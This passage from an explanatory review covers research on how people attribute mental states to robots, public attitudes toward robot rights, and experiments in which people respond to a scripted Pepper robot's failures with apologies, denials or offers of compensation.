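The participants also played a game in which a virtual version of the robot made offers about how to divide resources. Those who had implicitly credited the robot with a second-order belief were less willing to accept offers they considered unfair, perhaps because an unfair offer is more annoying when it seems deliberate. But this group was only about 29 people (19% of 155), and their own predictions determined who was in it. A suspicious person might both expect the robot to see through the trick and refuse a bad offer, so suspicion could explain the refusals instead of the belief attributed to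 the robot.

The implicit attributions did not affect participants' explicit assessments of the robot's ability to reason about other minds. Seeing the robot point out the right cup changed those assessments but not how participants played. So the conflict that the review had found between studies also appeared within a single experiment.

In their workshop paper on the same data, Thellman and de Graaf worried that people may expect more of robots than robots can deliver. They argued in 2023 that robots act mainly on first-order beliefs and desires and have no working theory of mind. The concern is reasonable but applies only to a minority, since roughly four in five participants did not expect the robot to find the ball.

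Their technical suggestion is more speculative. They argued that reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to feedback, may be unable to correct people's mistakes about a robot's second-order beliefs. They suggested instance-based learning instead, in which the system stores examples of different strategies and can add a new one when an old one fails. The evidence came from a computer model of how five-year-olds reason about false beliefs, not from a robot noticing and correcting an adult's misunderstanding.

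### Do people mean it?

The main objection to using people's words to study whether they attribute minds to robots is that someone can say a robot "wants" something without believing that it has a mind. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as if they had motives, though presumably few believed that the shapes had minds. The distinction also matters for ethics, because someone who only talks as if a robot had feelings has little reason to think that anyone can hurt it.

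The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this way of talking a theoretical basis with the "intentional stance", which means predicting and explaining what a system does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (2019), Thellman and Ziemke argued that researchers tend to confuse this stance with folk psychology and theory of mind. They have also distinguished which mental states people attribute to robots from whether people think those states are real. They knew of no evidence that thinking the states are real affects how well people predict behaviour. If they are right, de Graaf and Malle can study how people attribute mental states to robots without settling whether robots have minds.

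Edoardo Datteri, a philosopher at the University of Milano-Bicocca, doubts that the two questions come apart so neatly. On his account, attributing a belief to a robot simply is believing that the robot has it. Anyone who truly attributes a desire to the robot with the glass of water is therefore committed to the desire's being real. What carries no such commitment is the sentence, because people can say "it wants her to drink enough" while holding very different views:

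- A realist believes that the robot literally has the desire.
- A reductionist believes that something non-mental makes the sentence true, such as a target in the robot's program.
- A fictionalist treats the desire as part of a story, much as one might say that Sherlock Holmes wants to solve a case.
- An eliminativist believes that the robot has no mental states, whatever people find it convenient to say.
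- An agnostic has no belief on the matter.

Datteri treats instrumentalism separately. An instrumentalist chooses to speak of a robot's desires because this helps to predict its behavior, and can do so without believing that the robot has any.

His case against Thellman and Ziemke depends on his definition of attribution. He defends the definition as plausible but admits that the two questions would be distinct again under a different one. Anyone who follows Dennett in regarding attribution as a strategy for prediction will not be persuaded. The list of views is useful either way, because it shows how much a single sentence can leave unspecified.

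Datteri notes that de Graaf and Malle did not explicitly aim to find out whether people believe robots' mental states are real, but he considers their results relevant because they concern spontaneous and genuine attributions. This seems a little generous, since he also warns that researchers often infer attributions too directly from what people say.

De Graaf and Malle's indirect measure deals with one part of the problem. The same person may speak of a robot's thoughts in an unguarded moment but deny on reflection that it has any, and a direct question would pick up only the denial. But a realist and a fictionalist could explain the robot's behaviour in the same words, including mental verbs, so coding those words cannot distinguish them. Researchers would have to ask a further question, such as whether the speaker could avoid "wants" or "thinks" without losing any meaning. Someone who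 happily replaces "it thinks she is thirsty" with "its timer went off" probably never meant "thinks" literally.

Behavior doesn't prove what people believe about a robot, either. The participants who bargained differently with the robot in the distraction experiment may have believed that it understood them, or they may have reacted without believing it, as people cry at films without believing that anyone has died.

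Datteri (2026) adds that people may attribute mental states to a robot and still expect it to act irrationally, whereas the intentional stance assumes a rational agent. Malle's theory faces a similar worry, since Miller notes that giving a reason implies that the agent was rational. The old woman might think that her robot wants to help but is very bad at it. She would explain the glass of water by the robot's good intentions, just as an admirer would, but she would also move the vase because she expects the robot to blunder.

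## Robot rights, robot mistakes and other work at Utrecht

People who explain a robot's behaviour by what it wants may also wonder whether they can treat it badly. De Graaf studied this question at Utrecht with Frank and Koen Hindriks. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2021) reported a pilot survey of 200 people in the United States. A journal article with the same title (de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) added respondents from Europe and Asia.

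### Why a robot might have rights

A moral patient is a being that can itself be wronged. A dog is a moral patient because it can suffer, so kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a parked car wrongs only the car's owner. If robots are moral patients, they could have rights that protect them as animal rights protect dogs.

Legal personhood doesn't require any of this. A company can own property and sign contracts although nobody thinks it has feelings. The law treats it as a person because this serves human interests, and it could treat robots as persons for the same reason. In 2016 a committee of the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", partly to deal with the damage they may cause. A coalition that included politicians, robotics researchers and legal experts objected in an open letter. Others have argued that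 existing rules on responsibility and product liability no longer protect everyone whose interests are at stake.

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh defend a third view, that a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it. A robot that a family has treated as one of its own for ten years might then have a claim that an identical robot in a warehouse lacks. De Graaf and her co-authors find this view interesting because, they write, robots cannot suffer and do not value things, which makes it hard to base rights on robots' own properties.

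That remark is in tension with their statement that they are not engaging in the debate. People disagree about whether robots can suffer, and anyone who thinks that only beings who can suffer are moral patients would take the remark as an answer. Later in the article, they say it is contested whether robots will ever feel pain. Both can be true if the remark is about today's robots and the later statement is about future ones, but they don't say so.

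### Turning human rights into robot rights

The researchers compiled a list of 20 rights. They took most from human rights declarations and treaties, three from a draft declaration on animal rights, one from the rights of corporations (entering into contracts) and one from a proposal about artificial intelligence (storing and processing data). They replaced the biological terms, so food became energy, health became updates and maintenance, and education became developing new capabilities. They changed the right not to be killed to a right not to be "terminated indefinitely", since somebody can always turn a switched-off robot back on.

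They also collected 21 reasons for granting robots rights from the academic literature and asked respondents to rate how convincing each was on a seven-point scale. Some reasons asked respondents to suppose that robots had a certain feature, such as the ability to feel pain or use language. Others were that humans could no longer be held responsible for what robots do, or that granting rights would be convenient. None was that people had grown attached to a robot or relied on it, so although the researchers present their study as in line with the relational view, they could not find out whether the public shares that view.

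Respondents also used two further sets of scales to rate what robots will eventually be capable of and which human traits they will have. The final sample had 439 people: 200 from the United States, 97 from the European Union and 142 from Asia. All used online platforms that pay people to take part in research, and they received two dollars for a survey that took about 11 minutes. Most said they never or rarely encountered robots in daily life, so many of their answers are first reactions to an unfamiliar question.

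### Energy and updates, but not the vote

The researchers grouped the rights using factor analysis, which finds sets of questions that people tend to answer alike. Thirteen rights formed a sociopolitical group, including voting, owning property, earning fair wages and crossing borders. Six formed a functional group, including receiving updates, having access to energy, processing data and not being abused. The researchers dropped the pursuit of happiness because it didn't fit either group well enough.

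Respondents were much more willing to grant the functional rights. The researchers put agreement with updates, energy, data processing and protection from abuse at about 80%. They don't explain the figure, but they later sorted respondents into three groups, and the two more favourable groups together made up a similar share (344 of 437, or 79%). If the figure comes from there, it is the share of people in groups that were favourable on average, and support for any single right could be higher or lower.

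A more serious problem is that it is unclear what respondents meant by a right. The researchers acknowledge that people may have read the functional rights as operating requirements. Someone can agree that a robot should have access to energy, just as a car should have petrol, without thinking that leaving the tank empty wrongs the car. The researchers suggest that people may similarly have understood the right not to be abused as a rule against damaging someone else's property. Future researchers could ask respondents whether an owner may let a robot's battery run down for good. Respondents who think only of operating requirements would say yes, since the owner no longer needs the robot to operate.

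The reasons also fell into two groups, one mainly of cognitive abilities, such as learning and using language, and the other mainly of matters of compassion, such as pain, feelings and conscience.

### Three groups of respondents

The researchers then grouped respondents by their opinions on rights and reasons, and looked within each group for the beliefs that best predicted willingness to grant rights. The table gives the strongest predictor for each group, with its standardised coefficient (β).

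| Group | More likely to be | View of future robots | Strongest predictor for sociopolitical rights | Strongest predictor for functional rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most willing (99 people) | From the US | They will think and feel | Belief that they will have cognitive abilities (0.420) | Belief that they will interact well with their surroundings (0.367) |
| In between (245) | From Asia | They will think but probably not feel | Belief that they will have feelings (0.437) | Belief that they will interact well with their surroundings (0.278) |
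| Least willing (93) | From Europe, aged 55 or over | They will be machines that interact well | Belief that they will have cognitive abilities (0.537) | Belief that they will have cognitive abilities (0.304) |

People in the middle group doubted that robots would ever have feelings, and those who doubted it less were more willing to grant robots sociopolitical rights. No other belief improved the prediction. This is the most interesting result, because one might expect voting to depend more on judgement than on feeling. Perhaps people think that only beings that care how things turn out should have a say in politics.

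De Graaf and her co-authors conclude that the public will have to agree on whether robots will ever develop cognitive and affective capacities before it can reach a broad consensus on their rights. The data fit this conclusion but do not establish it, because respondents gave their beliefs and their opinions on rights in one sitting, and someone enthusiastic about robots may both credit them with more abilities and grant them more rights. The researchers also used a stepwise procedure to select the predictors from the same data, which tends to make the selected predictors look stronger than they are. Even so, the predictors explained only 14% to 41% of the differences within a group.

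The three groups differed significantly by continent and by age, but the article's conclusion reports no strong relation between such factors and willingness to grant rights. That conclusion is defensible because a difference can be statistically significant and still small. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.17 for continent and 0.11 for age when calculated from the published test results, and both values are weak. In the abstract of the earlier pilot, de Graaf and colleagues had instead written that attitudes depend on age and experience.

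Even these weak links may not reflect culture, and the researchers call a cultural interpretation premature. They surveyed the Americans in April 2020 and everyone else in May 2021. The Asian respondents were recruited through a different platform and were younger and better educated. The Europeans and Asians also had to pass an English test, which 72 of the 172 Europeans failed.

### Other surveys of the public

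De Graaf and her co-authors wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first study of what laypeople think about granting robots rights. But Gabriel Lima and colleagues had published *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* in October 2020, five months before the pilot appeared. They asked 1,270 people online about 11 possible rights. Respondents opposed most of these rights but supported protecting robots and AI systems from cruelty. This agrees with the Utrecht result on abuse and makes it a little harder to explain that result as concern for property, because "cruelty" doesn't sound like a word for damaging someone's belongings.

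In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported on a newer, nationally representative American survey. They found that 38% of US adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI. The question already assumed that the AI was sentient, so people could agree completely about what robots are capable of and still disagree about their rights.

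What people say about abusing robots may also differ from what they do. In *The Influence of Perceived Gender on Robot Abuse* (Bagchi, 2023), a master's thesis that de Graaf supervised, 64 participants punished and rewarded a robot while it worked. An experiment like this records behaviour, which a survey can't. But the procedure included punishment, and someone who follows it in a laboratory might never mistreat a robot unprompted.

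### When a robot cheats

De Graaf's work on trust considers the opposite possibility, that a robot might wrong a person. Malle and Ullman, her former colleagues at Brown, define trust as accepting vulnerability to someone because one expects them to act in certain ways. Performance trust means expecting them to be capable and reliable, and moral trust means expecting them to be honest and well-meaning. A robot can lose performance trust by doing its job badly and moral trust by being selfish. Trying to regain lost trust is called trust repair.

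*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy and colleagues, 2025), which de Graaf co-wrote, compares five ways a robot can respond to its own failure: apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence. In an online experiment, participants worked with a robot that repeatedly failed. Moral failures damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did. Compensation was the most effective response, as it increased trust and willingness to collaborate and reduced discomfort.

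In *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, a master's thesis supervised by de Graaf, Nagy (2023) describes in detail an experiment with the same five responses. Participants played seven rounds of a computer game with Pepper, which they saw only as a picture. In each round, player and robot searched separate parts of a maze for coins for 30 seconds. Each then decided, without knowing the other's choice, whether to put the coins towards a team score or keep them. If both shared, the game multiplied their scores, so teamwork produced a much higher score than playing alone. A player who shared while Pepper kept its coins got nothing.

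For three rounds Pepper found coins and shared them. In the last four rounds it failed in one of two ways. For some participants it went on sharing but had found no coins, a failure of competence. For others it found plenty and kept them, a failure of integrity. The team scored zero either way, so any difference in people's reactions had to come from how they understood the failure, not how much they lost.

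After each failure, Pepper either sent a message or said nothing. Nagy had first tested the wording on 20 other people to make sure that an apology, for example, came across only as an apology. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of the 217 participants whose data Nagy kept, with the two kinds of failure weighted equally.

| Pepper's response | Performance trust | Moral trust | Willingness to work with it again |
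|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 4.15 | 3.57 | 3.95 |
| Silence | 3.96 | 3.48 | 3.31 |
| Denial | 3.77 | 3.10 | 3.39 |
| Explanation | 3.26 | 3.32 | 2.78 |
| Apology | 3.34 | 2.83 | 2.60 |

Compensation has the highest average in every column, but silence is close behind on both kinds of trust, and compensation did not significantly beat it on any of the three measures. The only statistically significant differences in the table are that compensation beat apology and explanation on performance trust, and beat apology on willingness. Apology understandably did worse than silence when participants rated Pepper's honesty after each round (2.77 against 3.99), because Pepper apologized and then did the same thing again, three times in all.

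Pepper also only promised compensation. It offered to find extra coins or give away some of its points, but it played the same way whatever it said. Nagy recognises that participants may have taken the messages as empty words. The result therefore shows how people respond to an offer of compensation, and a robot that kept its promise might do much better.

The explanations are hard to compare. After a competence failure, Pepper might say that its sensor was not working, which in Malle's theory is a cause. After an integrity failure, it might give an unflattering reason, such as that it had found a lot of coins and wanted to keep them. A listener could reasonably forgive the first and resent the second. De Graaf and Liefooghe had argued in their workshop paper that apologies suit competence failures and denials suit integrity failures. Nagy found no sign that the best response depends on the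 kind of failure, but two of the ten experimental groups had only 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed such a pattern.

The messages had no detectable effect on whether participants went on sharing their coins in the game, so the case for compensation rests on their ratings of Pepper. The statistical test seems to have covered all seven rounds, including four in which participants chose before they had seen Pepper fail, which would have made any effect of the messages harder to detect. The kind of failure did affect sharing. When Pepper stayed silent, 61% of participants kept their coins in the last round if it had been selfish, compared with 22% if it had merely found nothing.

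One participant complained about having to rate the emotions or intentions of something programmed for a particular task. Others may have felt the same and given a rating anyway. A low score for honesty could then mean that the participant thought the program was set up to take their points, which is a judgement about its programmers.

### The same question with a robot in the room

*Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025) reports a similar laboratory experiment. According to Melot Chesnel's (2024) thesis on the study, participants played collaborative games with a Pepper robot that either played badly or cheated. Afterwards it apologised, denied the failure or offered compensation.

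In the laboratory, cheating reduced moral trust more than bad play did, while bad play reduced performance trust more. Only the first effect appeared in Nagy's experiment, where a selfish Pepper lost as much performance trust as an incompetent one. Nagy suggests that people may count loyalty as part of a teammate's performance. The laboratory result suggests that this doesn't happen in every game, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to single out the robot's physical presence as the cause.

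Denial made participants more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, whichever way the robot had failed. The published summary reports no general advantage of compensation over apology, so the main result of the online experiment still needs a clear replication. The laboratory study also didn't include a silent robot, although silence had been the strongest alternative to compensation online.

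Mélot-Chesnel and de Graaf also measured how much people tend to trust robots in general. This tendency made no difference on most scales, but people who had it very strongly were far more willing to work with the robot again after an apology. The researchers suggest that robots should assess how trusting a person is and respond accordingly. If the finding holds up, it could explain why earlier studies disagree about apologies. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies found that trust repair has some effect but that apologies don't always work, according to a University of Michigan article (Hindi, 2025).

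A robot that adapted its apologies in this way would work best on the people already most inclined to trust it, whether or not it deserved their trust. De Graaf and her co-organisers had argued in 2018 that people's trust should match what a machine can do, and Nagy's thesis also warns against simply maximising trust. Pepper failed four times running in the online game, so the participants who stopped sharing their coins had judged it correctly, and a more persuasive message would have lost them points. To find out whether trust repair helps people, researchers would need to test a robot that improves after its mistake for some groups of participants but not for others. A good message would get people to return sooner to the improved robot without persuading them to stay with one that hadn't improved.
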